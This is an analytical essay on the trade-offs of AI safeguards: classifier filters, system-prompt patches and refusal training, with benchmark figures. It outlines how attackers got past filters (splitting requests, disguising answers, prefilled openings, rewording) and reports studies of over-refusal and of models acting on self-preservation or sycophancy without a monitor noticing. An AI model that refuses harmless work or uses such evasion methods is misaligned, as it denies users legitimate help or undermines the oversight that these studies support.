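The original design judged requests and answers separately. Attackers exploited this by scattering a request among harmless material, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a filter that hadn't seen the question. Such tricks also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues found this only somewhat reassuring, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that reduced capability less.

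A classifier that judges each answer alongside its question replaced the request classifier. It roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but used 50% more computing than the older design. A check that uses less computing was then put in front, so that the new classifier would run only on suspicious exchanges.

In the final system the cheap check is a probe on the model's activations. The model has to compute these numbers anyway to write its answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

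p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w holds the learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model like Google's Gemma 3 27B. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

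A probe that gives a verdict at every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, and a single one can cut off a harmless answer. The researchers therefore averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training to reduce the effect of isolated spikes. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Their training method therefore gives most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm scores are highest, so that the probe doesn't learn to flag innocent openings.

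The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic as a shadow deployment (a trial alongside the existing service), and it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. The share would be higher for a model that uses less compute, because the second classifier would still need the same amount.

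### How large the saving was

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused far fewer requests than the 0.38% figure from 2025 suggests.

| System | Computing, as a share of the rebuilt older system's | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
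| One classifier that judges question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt version. This is probably a better comparison than the 0.38% figure, which came from a different sample a year earlier. The final system refuses more requests than the two intermediate ones, but its big advantage is that it uses less compute.

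The 3.5% is a share of the older filter's computing, not the model's. If the older filter added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 1%.

These savings count only if the new system stops as much harm as the older one, and it seems to. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, whereas the older system's rate would have produced 3.7. If both systems had the same rate, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the new system is safer. But it gives no sign that Anthropic achieved the savings by weakening protection.

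Scientists may have gained less than the average user. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The second stage will clear some of these requests, but the paper doesn't give a refusal rate for chemists or biologists.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model.

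Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic widened the filter to almost all biology queries because it was worried about well-funded attackers and because the new model was much better at practical science. For example, with no special training, the model was better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

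Anthropic says Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which made up more than 95% of the company's early data. In the rest, fallback made false positives less disruptive without requiring a more accurate classifier, but it couldn't help people whose work depended on the blocked ability. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so a security team gained little from using the newer model for that work.

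One security practitioner complained to SecurityBrief that routine defensive terms, such as CVEs (catalogue entries for publicly known software flaws), frequently triggered the fallback. The practitioner also misread Anthropic's 5% figure as a false positive rate, when it is the share of sessions with any fallback, justified or not. In Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the founder of a company that routes requests between models said users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

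False positives rose before they fell. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flagged more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In the company's own tests, much weaker models, including Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, programmers got more false positives for very little extra safety, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the bypass as minor.

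Anthropic considers scanning public systems and testing encryption protocols low-risk, but blocked a large fraction of such requests to be more certain of catching dangerous requests. It didn't intend to block debugging or secure coding, but expected to block some requests for both.

On August 7, Anthropic released the retrained biology classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. By the time of the release, that model was Opus 5, so the remaining fallbacks probably lowered answer quality less than before. Users still joked about the refusals, and Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, quotes one who complained that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

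The dates support Anthropic's argument that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The better filter arrived 59 days after launch, and Fable 5 was available for about 40 of those days. If the filter would have taken as long to build without a launch, launching first gave everyone outside biology about 40 days' use of the model.

The 85% drop in biology fallbacks that Anthropic measured is harder to interpret, because the company doesn't say how many fallbacks there were before or after, or how many dangerous requests each version caught. It says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The narrower filter is more useful, but people outside the company can't tell whether it protects as well as the old one.

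Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, while Axios reports roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. These measures differ because interventions include correct blocks. Some of the drop may also come from a policy change, since Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Axios also reports 85% fewer biology interventions, but this looks like the August improvement again. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's.

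The evidence on protection is better for the cybersecurity filter than for the biology filter. An automated attacker with 400 calls to the model per attempt did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, although Fable 5.1's filter blocked much less defensive coding. It still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5's filter did.

Anthropic also tested the new model with and without its safeguards, which directly measures how much they reduce capability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult command-line tasks that emphasise science and engineering, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The weights are identical, so the filters lowered the score by about 5 points, although the margin of error is nearly as large. The gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was about 3 points. That difference could easily be noise, but there is reason to expect such gaps to grow, because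 each fallback loses more capability if the main model improves and the fallback model stays the same. Even with the filters, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

### Is there a free lunch?

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue that drawbacks like these are unavoidable. They hypothesise that any attempt to reduce the harm that gets past a guardrail (their term for a filter) will "necessarily" make answers less useful, block more benign content or add delay.

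They tested 22 guardrail set-ups on five collections of mostly ordinary or harmless-looking prompts and five collections of attacks. They scored each with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the detection rate. Many results fit the hypothesis. Microsoft's Azure filter scored 1.000 on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but only 0.010 on one set of attacks. Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 0.994 on advanced jailbreaks, but only 0.112 on a popular collection of everyday prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when told to reason about each case, did well against most attacks but took more than eight seconds per prompt.

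Other results don't show a trade-off between safety and usability. A filter from Enkrypt AI beat one from Guardrails AI on all ten collections and was also faster, so a customer who switched would gain safety, usability and speed. The researchers work for Enkrypt, so this comparison isn't neutral. But Gemini 2.0 Flash with detailed instructions also equalled or beat OpenAI's moderation filter on all ten, though it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer.

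The hypothesis is right about a single classifier whose developer can adjust only the score that triggers a block. Lowering that score blocks more harmful requests but also more benign ones. A better classifier need not have the same costs, and comparing products at one moment can't show that it must. Refusals, compute use and the rate of discovered weaknesses all fell between Anthropic's rebuilt older system and its final one, so the word "necessarily" makes the hypothesis too strong.

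With the methods available at any given time, developers do have to trade safety against usefulness, as Anthropic did when it blocked the Amazon technique. Better methods also take work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

Because the drawbacks of classifiers have shrunk, early versions are a poor basis for the larger claim that patches degrade capability. Someone who judged classifiers by the 2025 system would have overestimated the extra computing they need by more than twentyfold. Specialists are still an exception, because better accuracy won't give a virologist access to work that Anthropic means to block.

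Even a filter with fewer drawbacks leaves the dangerous ability in the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was, and a mistake left Anthropic's contractors without the weapons filters for almost a year. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would not have this problem, but it might also know less ordinary biology. Finding out which approach preserves more capability would require training such a model and comparing it with a filtered one on the same benign questions, after checking that both gave attackers equally little help. Anthropic's accounts of its classifiers include no such comparison.

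## System prompt instructions used as patches

A model reads its system prompt before it writes anything, so an instruction placed there can change every answer. A classifier, by contrast, either blocks an answer or leaves it as it was.

### How an added instruction works

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot wrongly tells patients that captopril and ibuprofen are safe to combine, and the pharmacy adds the line "Never say that two medicines are safe to take together" to the system prompt. The model's weights stay the same, but the model calculates the probability of each next token from all the text before it, which now includes the new line. "Yes" becomes less likely after a question about ibuprofen, and "ask your pharmacist" becomes more likely. If the pharmacy deletes the line, the old probabilities return.

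The pharmacy can't know beforehand who will ask about ibuprofen, so it puts the line at the start of every conversation. The line probably makes no difference when somebody asks about opening hours, but it may prevent a correct answer when somebody asks about captopril and paracetamol, which most patients can take together.

Unlike a filter, a prompt patch can lower the score on any task. Suppose a fault spoils 1 answer in 1,000, and the patch raises the score on those answers from 0 to 0.80. This raises the average score by 0.0008. If the patch also lowers the score on every other answer by 0.001, the chatbot becomes slightly less useful overall, and an ordinary test would be far too small to detect the difference.

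### Correcting who appears in pictures

DALL-E 2 drew CEOs mostly as white men because its training images were skewed. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that filtering the training data also "created or amplified" biases towards certain demographics. OpenAI tried to correct the bias its filters had added, which was a root-cause fix, but left the bias in the original data for further study.

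OpenAI then patched the rest with a "system level" technique, which it announced in July 2022 in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The technique applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". It worked by adding words to the prompt, which the announcement didn't mention and which Biderman and colleagues describe as done secretly. Users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The added words probably spoiled some pictures, since "a tenth-century Viking" also describes a person without specifying race or gender, but OpenAI gave no figure for this.

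Google ran into this problem in February 2024, three weeks after it let users of its Gemini app generate pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people. Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts.

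Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people. The pause blocked even requests for a picture of a person walking a dog, the kind of request the tuning had been meant for.

Raghavan writes only of "tuning", which could mean words added to the prompt, further training or both, so the Gemini case may not have been a prompt patch. Either way, Google applied a correction meant for requests that don't specify which people to show to requests where the historical context already did. An exception might have helped, like the one in OpenAI's Codex instruction about goblins that allows mention of relevant creatures, but the model would still have had to recognise when it applied.

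### How many instructions a model can follow

A new patch adds to the instructions already in the prompt. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested three models with between 1 and 20 randomly chosen instructions, such as a word limit or a required heading, and checked the answers with a program. The models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. When given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

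Conflicts between instructions caused much of the decline, as Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) also found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*. For example, an answer in JSON, a strict data format, can't include the headings that other instructions required. Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 were impossible to satisfy together, and models failed on about 12% of the rest much more often than their success with each instruction alone would predict. These results probably overstate the loss in a real product, because a careful developer wouldn't give contradictory instructions, such as asking for at most 50 words and at least 150.

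Models can follow many more instructions when the instructions are simple and similar. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) estimates that GPT-4o mini can handle 37 or 38 rules for replacing one word with another and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. It also cites a 2025 test in which the best of 20 models included 68% of 500 required words in a business report.

Getting every rule right is much harder. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for short essays that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all of them in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Some decline is simple arithmetic. If a model follows each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all n with probability pⁿ. The open model Qwen 27B comes close to this pattern with p at 0.95:

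| Rules | Predicted share of perfect essays, 0.95ⁿ | Qwen 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 59% | 94% |
| 20 | 36% | 35% | 75% |
| 40 | 13% | 9% | 24% |
| 80 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Sonnet 5's score with 10 rules implies that it followed each one 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have followed all 40 rules in 77% of essays, but it did so in only 24%. Adding rules therefore made it less reliable on each one. A developer who adds a patch may weaken an older one in the same way, without getting an error message.

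Instructions can also interfere with the task itself. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added one formatting rule to standard test questions. On arithmetic word problems, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. On trivia questions, no model lost as much as one percentage point. Mittal's summary also mentions a fall from 93% to 27%, but that compares single problems without a formatting rule to sets of three problems with one, so the fall can't be attributed to the rule alone. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that asking open models for a structured format in the prompt lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 57.3%.

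### Does "do not mention X" backfire?

Many prompt patches are prohibitions. Mittal found that models almost always obeyed bans on particular words or on commas, even while doing another task. People often suspect that naming a forbidden word makes a model more likely to use it, and this result is only limited evidence against that, because the banned words were seldom the obvious ones to use.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", in one word without using the natural answer. On prompts where the model had a less than 20% probability of giving that answer without this restriction, it broke the restriction in 5% of samples. The rate rose to 44% on prompts where the probability was 80% or more.

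In the second group, the ban lowered the probability of the forbidden word by about 56 percentage points, averaged over Rana's results for successes and failures. In the first group, the average effect was close to zero, because the ban lowered the probability by 2 points in the 942 prompts where the model obeyed but raised it by 41 points in the 62 where it didn't. So a ban can backfire, mostly when the model was unlikely to use the word anyway.

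This matters for a system prompt patch because the patch precedes every request, and most requests have nothing to do with the forbidden subject. However, Rana tested one small model on questions whose expected answer was the forbidden word. A model asked to fix a spreadsheet is much less likely to write "goblin", whether or not the word is banned.

Two other experiments suggest why a ban might backfire. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a banned concept remains detectable in a model's activations, less so than a concept the prompt just mentions, but much more so than one it omits. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that the banned word's rebound grew when longer or related text followed the ban, while repetition helped to suppress the word. Where possible, developers may do better to describe the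 behaviour they want without using the unwanted word.

### The price of cautious wording

The largest measured loss comes from medicine. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt meant to stop models from giving confident diagnoses when important facts were missing. The prompt made models list the evidence they had and lacked, and avoid a definite diagnosis if it was insufficient. One AI judge found that overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. A second judge found about half that reduction, and doctors who reviewed a sample of disputed answers sided with the second.

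Afrasyab then looked at cases that contained all the necessary information, where the prompt was not needed. With the prompt, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5 still made nearly all of its correct diagnoses, while Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75% to 17% because it did not commit to a diagnosis in most cases. A single AI model judged which diagnoses were correct, so the exact figures are provisional, but marking errors are unlikely to explain a 58-point fall.

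Results for other safety prompts also vary by model. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested one on 56 harmless computer tasks, and *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested another on 100 harmless but sensitive questions.

| Added instruction | Model | What the test counted | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't diagnose on insufficient evidence | GPT-5.5 | Correct diagnoses | −2 |
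| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct diagnoses | −7 |
| | Grok 4.3 | Correct diagnoses | −10 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Correct diagnoses | −58 |
| Watch for common attacks | Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless tasks completed | −8.9 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | Harmless tasks completed | −5.4 |
| | Qwen3 8B | Harmless tasks completed | 0 |
| | Qwen3 32B | Harmless tasks completed | +3.6 |
| Consider possible harm before answering | GPT-oss-20b | Harmless questions refused | +7.0 (from 4.7% to 11.7%) |

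Each change on the computer tasks was a difference of two to five tasks, so chance could explain any one of them. The over-refusal result is consistent with *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), which also found that prompts putting safety first made models refuse harmless requests more often.

A safety prompt could raise refusals because the model has become better at recognising harm, or because it has become readier to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two in 13 models. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe ones, then

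d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model tells harmful and safe requests apart better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

The study compared vague prompts, such as "prioritize safety", with explicit ones that also told the model to refuse when unsure. The explicit prompts lowered c, the threshold for refusing, from 0.506 to 0.363. They hardly changed d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones; it went from 2.36 to 2.41. With these average values, a model given explicit prompts would refuse 80% of harmful requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%. The safe requests were chosen to look dangerous, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these figures suggest. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only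 28 to 30 requests per prompt, so the evidence for them is thin.

Changing the wording of a system prompt therefore works mainly like changing the score at which a classifier blocks a request. It is useful if a model refuses too little or too much, but it won't do much for a model that can't tell a toxicologist's request from a poisoner's.

### When a prompt patch is a good choice

Developers use system prompts as patches because they can be changed quickly, which is why OpenAI used one to curb GPT-4o's flattery. A company that uses another developer's model may have no other way to change the model's behaviour.

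Prompt patches are also easy to test. Our pharmacy can put the same 1,000 questions to the same model with and without its new line, and delete the line if the answers get worse. The test is worth repeating whenever the pharmacy switches models, because the same prompt can affect two models very differently. When Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 received the same caution prompt, one lost 58 points and the other lost 2, a difference nobody could have predicted from the prompt's wording.

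A short instruction may do no measurable harm. Qwen3 8B completed as many harmless tasks with the safety prompt as without it, and Mittal's formatting rules had almost no effect on trivia performance. Rewriting longer prompts can help. When Anand and Chattaraj had a model reorganise a set of instructions and specify which should take priority in a conflict, the share that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11 percentage points, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not improve.

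Auditors can read an instruction, unlike a change to billions of weights, but only if the developer publishes it. After xAI released Grok's system prompt, anyone could read Grok's instructions. DALL-E 2's users had no way to look up the words OpenAI was adding to their prompts.

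## Refusal training and its effect on reasoning

Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests without needing instructions in the system prompt every time it is used. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with an answer that declines it, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. One pair might be "How do I give my uncle an overdose without him noticing?" and "I can't help with that."

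### Between a patch and a repair

A model can help a poisoner because it knows about poisons and tends to answer whatever people ask. Refusal training targets the tendency to answer and leaves the knowledge in place. If the model learns to recognise requests for help with poisoning, however people word them, the training has changed what produced the behaviour. If it only learns to give a stock refusal when it reads "overdose", the training is a symptom patch, even though the patch is stored in the weights.

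Some evidence suggests that refusal training teaches a model rather little. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on just ten examples. The share of harmful requests it responded to safely rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on which of three datasets the examples came from. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is dangerous about explosives, fraud and hacking, so it must have known most of this already. But the training didn't teach it when to refuse. The three versions trained this way also refused between 48% and 70% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the original had refused none.

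Refusal also depends heavily on how an answer begins. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with a copy of itself that had safety instructions in its prompt. The two differed most in the first ten tokens, and on openings such as "Sure" and "Certainly". An attacker who can write the first words of the answer can exploit this. Training reduced that attack's success rate to under 4% on all five models tested. An attack that keeps rewording the request still worked in 13% to 34% of attempts, so refusal training only partly passes the breadth test.

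### How harmless requests get refused

If every training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, a model that refuses everything fits the examples perfectly. So does a model that refuses based on features the harmful requests share, such as the verb "kill", even though that verb also appears in harmless questions about closing a frozen computer program.

Adding harmless requests with proper answers to the training data helps reduce over-refusal. One of Xie and colleagues' datasets, R1-ACT, has 100 of these among its 959 examples. The model refused 19% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, after training on the full dataset, compared with 56% after training on only ten of its harmful examples.

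In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 after several kinds of safety training. They also trained their own model with and without harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Safety training | Harmless look-alikes refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
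| R1-ACT | 49% | 79% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
| SAVeR² without look-alikes | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR² with look-alikes | 22% | 96% |

The look-alikes more than halved over-refusal, but safe responses fell by three percentage points. STAR-1 did better than R1-ACT on both measures, so a developer doesn't always have to accept more over-refusal to get more safety. As with the tests of safety prompts, ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than in these tests.

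Tests of knowledge and mathematics can fail to detect the problem. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), a safety prompt lowered Llama 3.2 3B's XSTest score from 92.0 to 68.8, and reinforcement learning with a written policy lowered it to 79.4. Neither method lowered the model's average score on the ability tests. The trained version also gave fewer harmful answers than the prompted one, so in this case changing the weights was better than prompting on both measures.

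Over-refusal varies widely among the leading models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested them on protein design requests, each written in three versions that differed mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, or a more tightly controlled target such as a toxin. In May 2026, 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same 141 requests. Refusal training can't explain the whole range. Almost all the refusals by Anthropic's models fell under a single reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that they came from the company's interface and not from the models' weights.

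A high refusal rate didn't mean good judgement. Grok 4.20 was best at refusing the riskiest requests while answering ordinary ones, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at making this distinction, and no better at detecting dual-use requests.

### The safety tax

Refusal training can make a model decline harmless requests (over-refusal), and it can also worsen the answers the model still gives. The largest measured losses are in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

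Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, which averaged 63.4% on three sets of science and mathematics problems but gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned one copy on 1,000 direct refusals, each preceded by the same line of reasoning, "I should not answer this question!" Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the reasoning average fell to 32.5%. That is lower than the 40.8% the original model scored before the reasoning training that turned it into s1.1-32B.

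Another copy was trained on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, in which a different model reasons at length about each request. Its average fell only to 56.3%, but it still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. The two losses can't be compared fairly, because training on direct refusals reduced harmful answers far more.

The losses didn't always come with better safety. When Huang and colleagues trained a third model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, it lost eight points on graduate-level science questions, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. In another of their examples, s1.1-32B could work out the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word before SafeChain training. Afterwards it still tried to answer, but wrongly concluded that there wasn't one.

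### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues suspected that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. Xie and colleagues built distribution-grounded refinement on this idea. Before training a model, they have it rewrite the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or includes discussion of the rewriting task, they keep the original. They then fine-tune the model on the resulting examples in the usual way and compare it with a baseline fine-tuned the same way on the original examples.

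Before any safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safe responses, original examples | Safe responses, rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The 30.2% improvement that Xie and colleagues report is the difference in the first row, measured in percentage points against ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with the model before safety training, the rewritten version still lost 9.1 points. Its rate of unsafe responses was also higher, at 3.7% rather than 0.5%, which is a small difference in percentage points but a sevenfold increase in failures. On STAR-1, the method gained only 3.4 points.

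The rewriting may work for a different reason from the one Xie and colleagues give. The direct refusals all contained the same line of reasoning, so rewriting made the examples more varied as well as more like the model's own output. The method helped least on STAR-1, which already had long, individual reasoning for every request. In another test, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% when they raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all. This is good evidence that the rewriting helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of familiarity from that of variety.

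Fu and colleagues went a step further. Even when a model wrote its own safety examples, ordinary fine-tuning makes it imitate every token of a fixed text, most of which has nothing to do with the decision to refuse. In their method the model answers each request afresh during training. A frozen copy of the model, which has additional safety instructions, reads the same answer and supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces

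Σₜ D(teacherₜ ‖ studentₜ)

where D measures how far the trained model's probabilities at token t are from the frozen copy's. Where the two agree, D is close to zero and the weights hardly change. Most of the correction therefore falls on the few tokens that decide between helping and refusing.

The table averages their results over five models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Reasoning and coding | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused |
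|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 54.1% | 0.7% |
| Another model's examples (SafeChain) | 63.8% | 41.3% | 1.6% |
| The model's own examples | 64.8% | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| Token-by-token correction of fresh answers | 67.9% | 12.5% | 7.0% |

The last method reduced harm the most and lowered reasoning scores by only 0.4 points on average, although the smallest model lost 3.7 points. It still increased over-refusal tenfold.

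Sun and colleagues reduce the damage by training on safety and reasoning together. At each step they calculate the change to the weights that safety calls for, gₛ, and the change that reasoning calls for, gᵣ. If the two conflict, so that gₛ · gᵣ is negative, they replace gₛ with

gₛ − (gₛ · gᵣ / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ

which removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. Their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 73.8% on ability tests after training and 73.4% before. Conventional reinforcement learning for safety got 72.5%, so most of the saving compared with Huang and colleagues' results probably doesn't come from this formula.

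### Training only on a model's weaknesses

A developer can also reduce the damage by training on fewer things. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* on Qwen3.5-27B, a much more capable model. Their examples targeted unwanted motives rather than harmful requests, so the experiment is more relevant to safety training in general than to refusals.

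The researchers first scored the model on five motives. It did badly on self-preservation, sycophancy and favouring AI over people, and fairly well on power-seeking and curiosity beyond its task. They then trained one copy on all five motives and another on only the three it did badly on. To see whether the training worked, they ran 400 simulated tasks and counted how often the model did something harmful without a monitor noticing.

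| Training | Average on five ability tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.24 | 32% |
| All five motives | 83.49 | 25% |
| The three weaknesses | 85.73 | 25% |
| The single worst weakness | 85.18 | 28% |

The broad and focused training suppressed the behaviour equally on average, which makes this comparison fairer than most. But each failure rate has a margin of error of about four points, so one could still suppress it somewhat better than the other.

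The difference in ability is less certain. More than half of the 2.24-point gap comes from two mathematics competitions, and on each the scores are consistent with a difference of one problem. Training on a single weakness also lowered ability more than training on three, which is hard to explain unless differences of about half a point are noise. The coding result is more convincing, since the broad training lowered that score by 3.8 points and the focused training by 0.4. The broad training presumably also used more examples, so the loss may come from the amount of training as well as what it targeted.

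### Judging the answer instead of the request

All these methods reduce the side effects of teaching a model to refuse, but in August 2025 OpenAI changed what it taught its models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge the intent behind a request and either comply fully or refuse. They illustrate the weakness of this approach with a question about the battery and wiring needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions requested the same information.

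The replacement, called safe completion, judges the answer. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h. The reward is

r = h × s

An answer that clearly breaks the safety policy receives no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but receives little reward because it is not very helpful. The model receives the most reward by giving as much help as the policy allows, including general explanations or safer alternatives.

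Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe completion, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on the others. People who compared answers about illicit behaviour found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. On questions related to biological weapons, safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale, with no loss of safety.

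The gain for benign requests was small. The biggest improvement, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, where the scoring gave flat refusals the lowest mark and credited safety advice or alternatives. That improvement makes the model more pleasant to use but recovers little of the lost capability, which concerns benign requests. The comparison also didn't include reasoning tests, so it doesn't show whether safe completion reduces the safety tax.

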